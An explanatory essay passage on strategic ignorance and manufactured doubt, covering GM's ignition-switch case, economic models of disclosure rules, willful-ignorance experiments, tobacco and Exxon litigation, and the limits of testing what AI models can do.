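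The omissions matter because the death reports might have shown what GM's product investigators knew years before 2012. But GM had sent those reports to NHTSA, so the regulator held some of the same scattered evidence and did not make the connection either. The group's conclusion that Valukas designed his report to prevent a prosecution is harder to support, because prosecutors charged GM anyway and praised it for handing over what the investigation had found. Still, the group had some reason for suspicion, since Valukas led a law firm that already worked for GM, and he later represented GM in the criminal settlement.

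### Fifteen deaths or 124

In 2015 GM acknowledged 15 deaths, but its compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, eventually paid claims for 124. GM counted only crashes in which the switch might have contributed to a failure of the frontal airbags. Such a count can miss deaths like that of the 29-year-old woman in the 2010 Georgia crash. She had allegedly lost her power steering, and nobody claimed that her frontal airbag should have inflated.

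The fund was deciding whether to pay families who had made claims, and Valukas had left Feinberg and the courts to determine which accidents the switch had caused. The fund's total is therefore not a count of deaths that GM knew about and hid. The figure of 15 is also not a reliable upper limit, partly because of missing data. The Cobalt's recorder could store the ignition's position after the power failed, but the Ion's recorder could not, so for some of the earliest deaths there is no record of whether the key had slipped.

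## Why a company may prefer not to test

GM employees used scales from a bait shop to measure how easily the Cobalt's key turned, so GM could have afforded the measurement at any time after it approved the ignition switch in 2002. Companies often care less about the price of a test than about what they will have to do once they have the result. Economists have worked out when a company that cares only about profit will choose not to learn of a hazard. Laboratory experiments suggest that many people avoid such knowledge even when having it carries no legal consequences.

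### When free information hurts

A person who decides alone and only for herself never loses on average by accepting free information, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. Suppose a woman has built a heater for her own workshop. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will start a fire, which would cost her $1,000, and a replacement heater costs $100. Without a test she should replace it, since using it would cost her $200 on average. With a free and reliable test, she needs to replace it only if it fails the test, which lowers her average cost from $100 to $20. If a replacement cost $2,000, she would use her own heater whatever the result, so the test would make no difference.

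This argument assumes that nobody treats the decision-maker differently for knowing the result. A company that learns of a hazard may have to report it, warn customers or recall the product, and a court may judge it more harshly for failing to act than if it had not known. Such a company cannot ignore a bad result and carry on as before, so even a free test can leave it worse off.

### The heater company's calculation

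Suppose the heater company is deciding whether to test a heater it already sells. The test costs $1 million, is perfectly reliable, and has a 20% chance of revealing a fire hazard. Disclosing a hazard would cost the company $50 million in recalls and lost sales, while a clean result would earn it an extra $5 million. If the heater is hazardous and the company discloses nothing, it will eventually pay $30 million to people whose homes burn. The table shows the company's average costs, in millions of dollars, under different legal rules.

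| Legal rule | Testing | Not testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary and nobody can prove what the company knew | 1 − 4 + 6 = 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Disclosure is mandatory | 1 − 4 + 10 = 7 | 6 | No |
| Disclosure is mandatory and liability for an untested hazard rises to 40 | 1 − 4 + 10 = 7 | 8 | Yes |

Under the voluntary rule, the company pays $1 million for the test. It has an 80% chance of a clean result that earns it $5 million, which is worth $4 million on average. If the test finds a hazard, the company keeps quiet, because it would then pay $30 million in liability rather than $50 million for disclosure. A 20% chance of paying $30 million costs it $6 million on average.

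Under the mandatory rule, a bad result costs the company the full $50 million, or $10 million on average, so it is better off not testing. Even a free test would only bring its average cost down to $6 million, the same as not testing. The company therefore has no results to disclose, although the rule is meant to inform buyers. Under the voluntary rule, buyers at least learn about clean results, but people who buy a hazardous heater get no warning under either rule.

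Raising the liability for an untested hazard makes ignorance more expensive. Anything above $35 million is enough to make the company test.

These figures are for a company that obeys the disclosure rule. If it could hide a bad result at the risk of a fine, hiding would cost $30 million plus the average fine, allowing for the chance that it isn't caught. The company would test and conceal any hazard if the average fine were below $15 million, and would stop testing if it were higher. Harsher fines for concealment can therefore lead a company to choose strategic ignorance. If liability for an untested hazard is $40 million, the company tests whatever the fine. It discloses a hazard once the average fine exceeds $10 million, because hiding it would still leave the company liable for the $40 million in a court that never learns of the test.

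Companies have more reason to test before a product goes on sale. If the heater company could fix a hazard before launch for $10 million, with nothing to disclose afterwards, the net cost of testing would be 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, a gain of $1 million. Companies are most tempted to stay ignorant when the product is already in people's homes or a redesign would be very expensive.

### When silence gives bad news away

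Silence helps the heater company only if buyers do not infer a bad result from it. Suppose that 100 companies have all tested their heaters, and that the expected harm to a buyer is spread evenly across the companies from $0 to $90. If buyers assume that a silent company's heater is average, they expect $45 of harm, so every company with a better result will publish it. The companies that are still silent then average $67.50, so those with better results than that publish too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, and buyers can infer its result.

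The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both described this process, called *unraveling*, in 1981. It requires that companies can prove their results and that buyers know every company has results. In 1985 Ronald Dye modeled a market in which buyers can't be sure of the second condition. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) explains that in his model some sellers have information and others do not, and buyers learn only part of what sellers know.

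Suppose 25 of the 100 heater companies have not tested, so they have no results to publish. Their heaters average $45 of harm. Of the 75 companies that have tested, 25 have results between $60 and $90, averaging $75. If those 25 stay silent, buyers face 50 silent companies whose heaters average $60 of harm. A company whose heater causes $65 of harm then gains by staying silent, because buyers expect its heater to cause only $60, and so unraveling stops at $60.

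The companies that tested and kept quiet benefit from the presence of companies that really don't know. The untested companies lose, since buyers expect $60 of harm from their heaters, which cause $45 on average. These companies would like to prove that they have no results. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that they can't, because an outside auditor cannot certify that a company does not know something. A government has a better chance of finding out, since it can demand documents and compel testimony under oath. But Polinsky and Shavell admit "some tension" between assuming that the state can detect hidden knowledge and assuming that an auditor can't.

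### How disclosure rules affect testing

A law requiring companies to disclose test results can give them a reason not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, conclude, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their model, so when silence is legal, buyers assume that a silent seller ran the test and disliked the result, and skipping the test gains the seller nothing. If the law punishes hiding results, buyers can infer that a silent seller has none, so a seller that skips the test can credibly claim ignorance.

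Tests usually cost money, and Polinsky and Shavell assume that the cost varies between companies. They find that companies still learn more under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, for two reasons. A company that gets a bad result can withhold it, and a company with no result loses sales because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad one. The heater calculation includes only the first effect, since not testing costs the company $6 million under both rules. It therefore understates the difference between the rules.

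Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Companies test less when they must disclose every result, but buyers see all the results there are. If disclosure is voluntary, companies test more and buyers hear about the good results. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple way to tell which effect is larger, but they say that if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should make them disclose everything.

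A company can test too much. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on information, some of which is foreknowledge that creates no value. A seller who can hide bad results may pay for a test just to get a better price. Shavell concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they learn, though buyers may need the right to stay silent, or they will not look for useful information.

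*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies Shavell's conclusion about sellers. If owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome. The engineer who noticed the hot casing already knows more than buyers do. The more he suspects a hazard, the more likely a test is to give his company something costly to disclose. If he thinks the chance is 50% rather than 20%, testing under the mandatory rule costs $23.5 million (1 − 2.5 + 25), against $15 million for not testing. Testing now leaves his company $8.5 million worse off, up from $1 million, although the test has become more important to buyers.

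Companies can also choose which test to run. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) predict that sellers who design their own tests will mostly use pass/fail certificates. Buyers learn from a pass that the product met the standard but not by how much, so the level of the standard matters a great deal. They conclude that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard.

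### Experiments on chosen ignorance

In these models, companies avoid information because it would cost them money. People also avoid it when they have much less at stake. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published the best-known experiment on this in 2007. Choosers picked between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. Their choice also determined what another, anonymous participant received. In the baseline version, choosers knew that the other person would get $1 under A and $5 under B. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) reports that 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more.

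In another version, there was an even chance that the other person's payments were swapped, so that A was better for both people. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button. According to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), 44% of choosers decided without clicking. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% of choosers picked the fair option, half the share in the baseline.

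Participants could find out for free, by clicking, what the other person would get under each option, and most people who knew gave up the extra dollar. Someone who had not clicked could still defend taking it by saying that the other person would get $3 on average under either option.

Larson and Capra suspected that some participants had only wanted to avoid an extra click or a short wait, so they replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the other person's payments and one that did not. Opening either took the same effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and the share of fair choices fell from 78% in the baseline to 22% when interests conflicted. Only 27 people made choices, so these percentages are rough.

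Larger reviews support the basic finding but give a smaller effect on behaviour. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were given it. In the original experiment, the drop was 37 points.

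Grossman and Hua put the rate of ignorance at 45% across 14 studies, but it ranged from 16% to 73% in individual studies. Some experiments, including some with Norwegian participants and some about donations, found no effect.

Small changes in design may explain part of the variation. In a 2014 experiment by Zachary Grossman, ignorance was most common when participants stayed ignorant unless they acted. It fell sharply when they had to choose whether to see the information, and fell further when they would see it unless they declined. This might mean that many people in the original experiment were just inattentive, and Grossman and Hua accept that inattention and limited memory may account for a sizeable share of ignorance. But laziness alone doesn't explain why participants readily looked up the information when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice.

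These experiments cannot show how many companies avoid tests. Participants typically decided alone, over a few dollars, with no legal duty to the other person and no job to lose. Big Think describes a version in which members of a group voted on payments to themselves and an outsider. That version is a little more like a company, but it still lacks managers, lawyers and regulators. A company might also be more careful than the people in it, for example because it routinely tests every new product.

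The experiments do show that people can avoid a fact about harm to others without being unusually callous or calculating their liability. The chief engineer who cancelled the fire test may have wanted to think well of himself as much as to protect the company's profits. The effect of defaults may also carry over to companies. If so, a company that runs every planned test unless a manager cancels it will learn more than one whose engineers have to ask permission each time.

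### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American law made ignorance the rational choice for many chemical manufacturers. Her main evidence is a 1984 study in which the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, estimated that there was no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce.

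Some of the missing knowledge was impractical to obtain. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, scientists would have to keep six million rodents for up to two years. Wagner calls such gaps "trans-scientific", borrowing the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term, and distinguishes them from *preventable* uncertainty, which remains only because nobody has paid for the research. The Council listed 33 laboratory tests that would give a rough idea of a chemical's dangers. One or two were enough for a basic screening, so a manufacturer that had not run even those could not blame the limits of science.

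Wagner's explanation begins with the burden of proof in court. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to show that the chemical more likely than not caused the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research this requires. If it has done none, the case will usually fail, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it has tested and found a risk, the victim's lawyers can use the result against it. Even an exemplary testing programme gives the manufacturer no reliable protection from lawsuits.

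Companies have other incentives not to test. Customers tend to assume that products are safe, so a clean result does little to increase sales. A manufacturer that reports a bad result to a regulator may face demands for more tests or restrictions on its product, while one with nothing to report will probably escape attention.

In the heater calculation, these conditions make testing unattractive even without a duty to disclose. Suppose a chemical company would pay only $5 million for an untested hazard, because few victims could prove what made them ill. A test that found the hazard would give victims that evidence and raise the payout to $30 million, while a clean result would be worth nothing to the company. Testing would then cost $7 million on average, made up of $1 million for the test and $6 million in expected payouts, compared with $1 million in expected payouts without testing.

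Polinsky and Shavell reach a more hopeful result for companies that are liable without fault. If buyers know they will be fully compensated for any harm, they have no reason to care about the risk, and a company loses no sales by disclosing it. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. But this result depends on victims being able to prove their cases, and Wagner had already criticised an earlier article by Shavell for assuming that they could get the evidence elsewhere. Her objection is strong for common diseases that appear decades later, but much weaker for a heater fire in someone's living room or a rare disease that points to one product. She accepts that ignorance may not protect a manufacturer in such cases.

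Manufacturers may have skipped tests for reasons other than fear of the results. Testing one chemical for cancer cost $2–4 million by 1996, and competitors could use the findings for free. Wagner also cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, which found that when many departments share the design of a product, managers may wrongly assume that someone else has tested it. This mistake is closer to the scattered knowledge at GM than to strategic ignorance.

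The Council found enough information for at least a partial health assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which generally need testing and approval before sale, but only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. This is good evidence that requiring tests leads manufacturers to do them, but weaker evidence that fear of liability kept the other manufacturers from testing, because cost could explain their inaction just as well. In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) proposes changing liability rules so that companies must disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

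## Public doubt and private knowledge in the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries

The chemical manufacturers Wagner wrote about benefited from unanswered questions. By the 1950s cigarette companies could not rely on this, because outside scientists were publishing evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. A company in that position can't hide the hazard, but it can persuade people that the evidence is weaker than its own staff think. *Manufactured uncertainty* is doubt that a company promotes in public when its own information leaves it less doubtful.

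Suppose a newspaper reports that the heater company's casings may be starting fires. The chief engineer has examined the burnt heaters and is 90% sure that the casing is to blame. The company's spokesman knows this, but tells reporters that house fires have many causes and that experts disagree about these ones. Both claims may be true, but reporters will assume that the company is as unsure as he sounds, so he is telling a half-truth. Manufactured uncertainty is this kind of concealment, in which a company hides how sure it is by presenting itself as genuinely uncertain.

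### The "Frank Statement" and the doubt memo

On 4 January 1954 American cigarette companies published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They were responding to studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, and to an experiment in which cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. The companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and no agreement among authorities on the cause. They also said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and promised to pay for research.

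TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* reports that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton advised tobacco companies to say that more research was needed instead of denying the findings on smoking and cancer. On the firm's advice, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which looked for other explanations of cancer rather than exploring the link with smoking.

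Some of the advertisement was defensible in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the government's later case against the companies, Judge Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's 1964 report.

The companies' claim to believe that cigarettes were harmless is harder to defend. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. One chemist's review does not establish what executives at several companies believed, but more evidence followed. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured North America and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, called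 the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the contrary evidence "scant".

In the best-known document, a 1969 marketing proposal, an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The full memo is weaker evidence of private knowledge than its fame suggests. The executive plainly wanted to spread doubt, but he also wrote that people within the business recognised that a controversy existed, and he may have believed this.

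Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's trade association, said in 1972 that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the passage from the court's opinion that quotes him.

### What the court found

The government sued the companies in 1999 under RICO, a federal law against racketeering, and Kessler heard the case without a jury. She ruled in 2006 that they had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers "in most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. On health, she found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964 and had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny it. The *Endgame Training Course* from ASH, an anti-smoking group, quotes her finding that they "publicly denied, distorted,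 and minimized the hazards of smoking for decades".

In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability and confirmed that a deliberate half-truth can be fraud. It sent parts of the injunction back to Kessler and told her to dismiss the claims against two trade organisations, which had already dissolved.

It also explained how to prove that a company intended to defraud. A court looks at the state of mind of the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved a statement, as it would under the normal rule for corporate crime. But it can infer their intent from circumstantial evidence, including a pattern of company research that supports a particular conclusion.

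Without a pattern of evidence linking them, a company's private knowledge and its later public statements may be too far apart to connect. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1994 the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. The contrast is damning for the company, but a prosecutor who accused Sandefur of lying would still have had to show what he believed in 1994, and a memo written 31 years earlier could not prove that by itself.

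### Research the companies avoided or hid

Cigarette companies also limited what they found out. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Background and Frequently Asked Questions*, the Justice Department alleged that the companies had agreed not to do certain biological research. SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement* quotes a 2002 deposition in which William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, said colleagues and superiors had told him that no manufacturer would do in-house biological research on cigarettes as sold. Such an agreement would protect each company from its rivals' results as well as its own.

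Farone's evidence was second-hand, and if there was an agreement, companies didn't always keep to it. In 1981 Frank Colby of Reynolds reported that Philip Morris had been running animal laboratories on its American premises for at least three or four years, contrary to what he called the "alleged" agreement. Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's director of research, had been asking for such work since 1968. In a memo summarised in SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*, he argued that the company needed its own data to counter the conclusions of public health studies. He hoped the results would help the company, but any such research risked producing results that didn't.

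Reynolds had its own animal laboratory, known as the "Mouse House". *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, by Bergman and Zill, reproduces a December 1969 memo written just after a meeting with a Reynolds scientist. The scientist had mentioned exposing rats to the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes and producing emphysema, a lung disease. Three months later, Reynolds closed the laboratory and dismissed 26 researchers. The timing alone proves little, because a company may close a laboratory to save money. But if Reynolds closed this one because of the rats, its silence concealed the emphysema and the closure kept it strategically ignorant of whatever the next experiment would have found.

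Philip Morris sent some of its research abroad. In 1970 a German laboratory called INBIFO came up for sale, and Wakeham recommended buying it because the company might do there "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country" (quoted in slides from the National Academies). Diethelm, Rielle and McKee (2004), in *The whole truth and nothing but the truth*, used internal documents to trace what happened next. A Swedish professor summarised INBIFO's reports and passed them on to the United States, under arrangements that hid the work from the public and from many people at Philip Morris. INBIFO published little of its research, and its unpublished reports included evidence that smoke from a cigarette's burning tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. At the time, the industry was denying that other people's smoke was harmful.

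Philip Morris was concealing knowledge in this case, since some of its senior executives knew about the research. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that a Minnesota judge had ordered the company to hand over its document indexes, including any from the INBIFO laboratory, after it failed to produce three indexes despite more than eight earlier orders.

Kessler's court found, in summary, that different cigarette companies at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents to maintain their public positions, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. Stopping research for those reasons is strategic ignorance. The finding does not depend on the alleged agreement about in-house research.

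### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In July 1977, James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's top managers that scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. Exxon later used a tanker to measure carbon dioxide at sea, and its scientists worked with academics on climate models. In 1999, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on "completely unproven climate models" or speculation.

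In a 2023 study in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes tested the accuracy of the company's own temperature projections. They found 16 projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, in internal documents and peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and compared each one with the temperatures later observed.

Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on whether the comparison allowed for differences between expected and actual greenhouse gas levels. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures will not change. The company's projections averaged 72%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

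These scores measure how accurate the projections were, not how confident the company's scientists were in them. The scientists had taken some of the projections from outside researchers, and an internal Exxon briefing in 1982 warned of serious warming to come but also said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was getting warmer. The study is better evidence against Raymond's remark, because by 1999 his company had more than twenty years of projections that broadly agreed with those of independent scientists, yet he described such projections as if they were guesswork.

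In an earlier study, from 2017, Supran and Oreskes directly compared private and public statements. They classified 187 documents by whether they acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers did, compared with only 12% of the company's opinion-style newspaper advertisements, 81% of which expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil says that people who claim "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusion. It has also attacked the 2017 study, partly because Mobil placed many of the advertisements before the merger, while Exxon did most of the research. This objection is fair for those years, since Mobil could not conceal what only Exxon's scientists knew, but it doesn't apply to advertisements after 1999. The company also points out that its scientists published their work, so it was not hiding the research from specialists.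 But work published in climate journals reaches few newspaper readers, just as what Boeing told one FAA office did not reach the office that set pilot training.

### The climate lawsuits

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018, alleging that the company told investors it was planning for one future cost of carbon regulation while using a lower one internally. The case went to trial in 2019, and Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for the company that December, finding that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. New York had dropped the claims that required it to prove intent, so it lost even under the easier standard. ExxonMobil often cites the ruling in its defence, but the state had not asked the court to decide whether the company misled the public about climate science. Ostrager wrote that this was a securities fraud case and "not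 a climate change case".

Dozens of American states, cities and counties have sued oil companies over what they told the public. Judges in Maryland and New Jersey have dismissed several of the suits, while Hawaii's highest court let Honolulu's proceed. Colorado's highest court let a suit by the city and county of Boulder continue in May 2025, and in February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' appeal. The companies argue that federal law rules out such claims under state law. If they win, many of the suits could end without any court deciding what the companies knew.

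### Comparing private and public confidence

The cigarette and oil cases suggest testing for manufactured uncertainty by comparing the confidence in a company's internal documents and decisions with the confidence it claims in public. Both must concern the same question at about the same time, and the people who approved the public statement must have known what the company's experts thought. In the newspaper example, the heater company fails this test because its spokesman suggests that nobody can tell, though he knows its engineer is 90% sure.

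A company's decisions can reveal more about what it believes than its memos do, because decisions cost money. In the 1990s Mobil, Shell and an Exxon subsidiary were developing a gas field off Nova Scotia, and the design specifications allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise due to global warming. This shows that the engineers took warming seriously, but not that they expected such a rise, because engineers also plan for things they think unlikely.

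The test is least useful when scientists really are unsure. A cigarette executive who said in 1954 that the link with cancer was unproven could have been sincere, and so could an oil executive who said in 1982 that nobody had yet detected warming. Each would have been misleading people only if he exaggerated his own experts' doubt. By the 1970s, a cigarette executive who said the same thing would have had to explain why he disagreed with the Surgeon General and his own chemists.

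A critic can also pick documents unfairly. The companies in the Minnesota tobacco case produced about 28 million pages, and anyone searching them could find a memo to support almost any view. This is a good reason to look for a pattern, as the D.C. Circuit did, and to check what happened to any missing documents. In 2004 Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v Philip Morris*.

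A company that stays ignorant can pass the test of whether its public doubts match its private ones. If Reynolds had closed its animal laboratory before any rats fell ill, its scientists would have been less sure of the danger, and the company's public doubts would have matched theirs. An investigator would then have to ask why the company stopped the research.

### Agnotology and Nelson's claim about AI

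The historian Robert Proctor, who has testified against cigarette companies, popularised the word *agnotology* for the study of how people produce ignorance. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* describes *Agnotology*, the 2008 book he co-edited, as examining the industry's efforts to "manufacture doubt". Proctor also includes in agnotology the ignorance that arises because researchers study one subject and neglect another, which may involve no deception.

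Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was acting director of the White House science office for part of 2022, applies the idea to AI companies under the name "algorithmic agnotology". Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab's Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (2025) reports that she compares it with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' efforts to sow doubt. In her summary in Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, about things that more research could reveal, from *stochastic* uncertainty, about things that are inherently unknowable. She argues that AI companies blur the two, so that their deliberate secrecy looks like a technical necessity.

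Wagner similarly distinguished preventable from "trans-scientific" uncertainty about chemicals. But Nelson's claim combines two accusations that need different evidence. A company may be strategically ignorant if it calls a question unanswerable when it could have answered it with more research, but it is concealing if it already has the answer and withholds it. Suppose an AI developer says nobody can know whether its model would help a novice hacker. A researcher could refute this with a good experiment, without seeing the developer's files. To show that the developer was hiding something, she would need to know what its staff had already found.

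*Field Theory* (Nelson, 2026), an essay on AI and social science, argues that AI systems are hard to examine because "commercial incentives and institutional arrangements make opacity profitable". For that passage, Nelson cites only a lecture she gave in 2025. A profit motive makes secrecy more likely but does not show what a company knows. The evidence she lists is companies' statements, media coverage and scholarly literature, which mostly show what is public rather than what companies know privately. She also describes companies as deploying systems they do not fully understand. That might be reckless, but it is different from understanding a system and hiding that understanding.

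Critics suspected the tobacco companies for decades before lawsuits brought out internal documents, so the lack of such documents from AI companies is no evidence that Nelson is wrong. Without them, though, her comparison with tobacco is still a hypothesis about what they would contain.

The analogy also fails for what companies say publicly about danger. Cigarette and oil companies played down the dangers of their products, while several AI developers said in 2025 that they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. AI developers also sell capability, so they have a reason to exaggerate what a model can do, whereas cigarette companies had no reason to exaggerate the risk of cancer. *The Black Box Myth* argues that the AI industry uses its own ignorance in several ways, including as a reason to fear AI and as a reason to think that nobody can regulate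 it properly. An investigator would therefore have to look for public claims that are too alarming as well as too reassuring.

In another respect AI companies are better placed to hide what they know. Doctors could study smokers without permission from Philip Morris, and climate scientists could measure the air without asking Exxon. Outsiders can study an AI model only as far as its developer lets them, especially before release. They may be unable to tell whether a developer that claims to be uncertain is withholding a result. Some of what the developer says it doesn't know may also be impossible for anyone to find out with current methods.

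## Why AI developers cannot fully know what their models can do

GM specified how much force it should take to turn its ignition key, and anyone with a suitable scale could check whether a switch met the specification. AI developers have no such specification for most of what a model can do. Training may enable a model to translate Welsh or find a flaw in a web server without anyone having planned it, and nobody can yet produce a full list of a model's abilities by examining the numbers inside it.

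Passing a test proves that a model has a capability, but failing one is at most weak evidence that it doesn't. A model that fails to break into a practice network may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it the wrong tools, stopped it too early or been unlucky. Testers therefore describe test results as a *lower bound*, meaning that the model can do at least this much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, stressed that its latest hacking results show minimum capabilities and not upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

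Passing a test can also show less about a model's abilities than the test's name suggests. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models attempted real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### What a run of failures can show

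A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a model that fails the same hacking problem 60 times, starting afresh each time, might still succeed on the 61st. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, the chance of 60 failures in a row is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. With 300 attempts, the chance that a tester sees no successes falls to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the success rate of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The bound is about 5% after 60 failures and about 1% after 300. A model with a success rate above the bound would fail every attempt in fewer than one in twenty such tests.

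Whether 1% is reassuring depends on how many people will try. If criminals attempt an attack 10,000 times with a 1% success rate, they will succeed about 100 times. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 attempts without a success. In AISI's hardest hacking test, a typical run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take about 51 years if done one after another, though a tester could do many of them at once.

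Many tests involve far fewer attempts. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, makes six independent runs at each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The rule of three is too rough for so few attempts, but under the exact formula six failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%. This uncertainty matters less to METR, which estimates performance across more than a hundred tasks, than it would to a developer asking whether a model can carry out one particular attack.

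The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so that any failure is due to chance. If a model fails because it lacks a tool, it will fail 300 times for the same reason, and the tester will learn little more than from the first attempt.

### One model, two harnesses

Much of elicitation consists of building a *harness*, or scaffold, which is the software that passes a task to the model, gives it tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. One demonstration of how much the harness matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out both the aim and the rules, and their scores depend on how few moves they need compared with people.

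*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 games, used them to test Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, with two harnesses. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew long. ARC Prize also varied *reasoning effort*, a setting that affects how much computing the model does before it acts.

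| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Someone who had used only the Standard harness could have repeated the test many times and still badly underestimated the model.

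Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The higher score is more useful to a regulator who wants to know the most a model can do, although a better harness might exist for harder games.

A score reported without its harness can easily mislead. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this comparison. In that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

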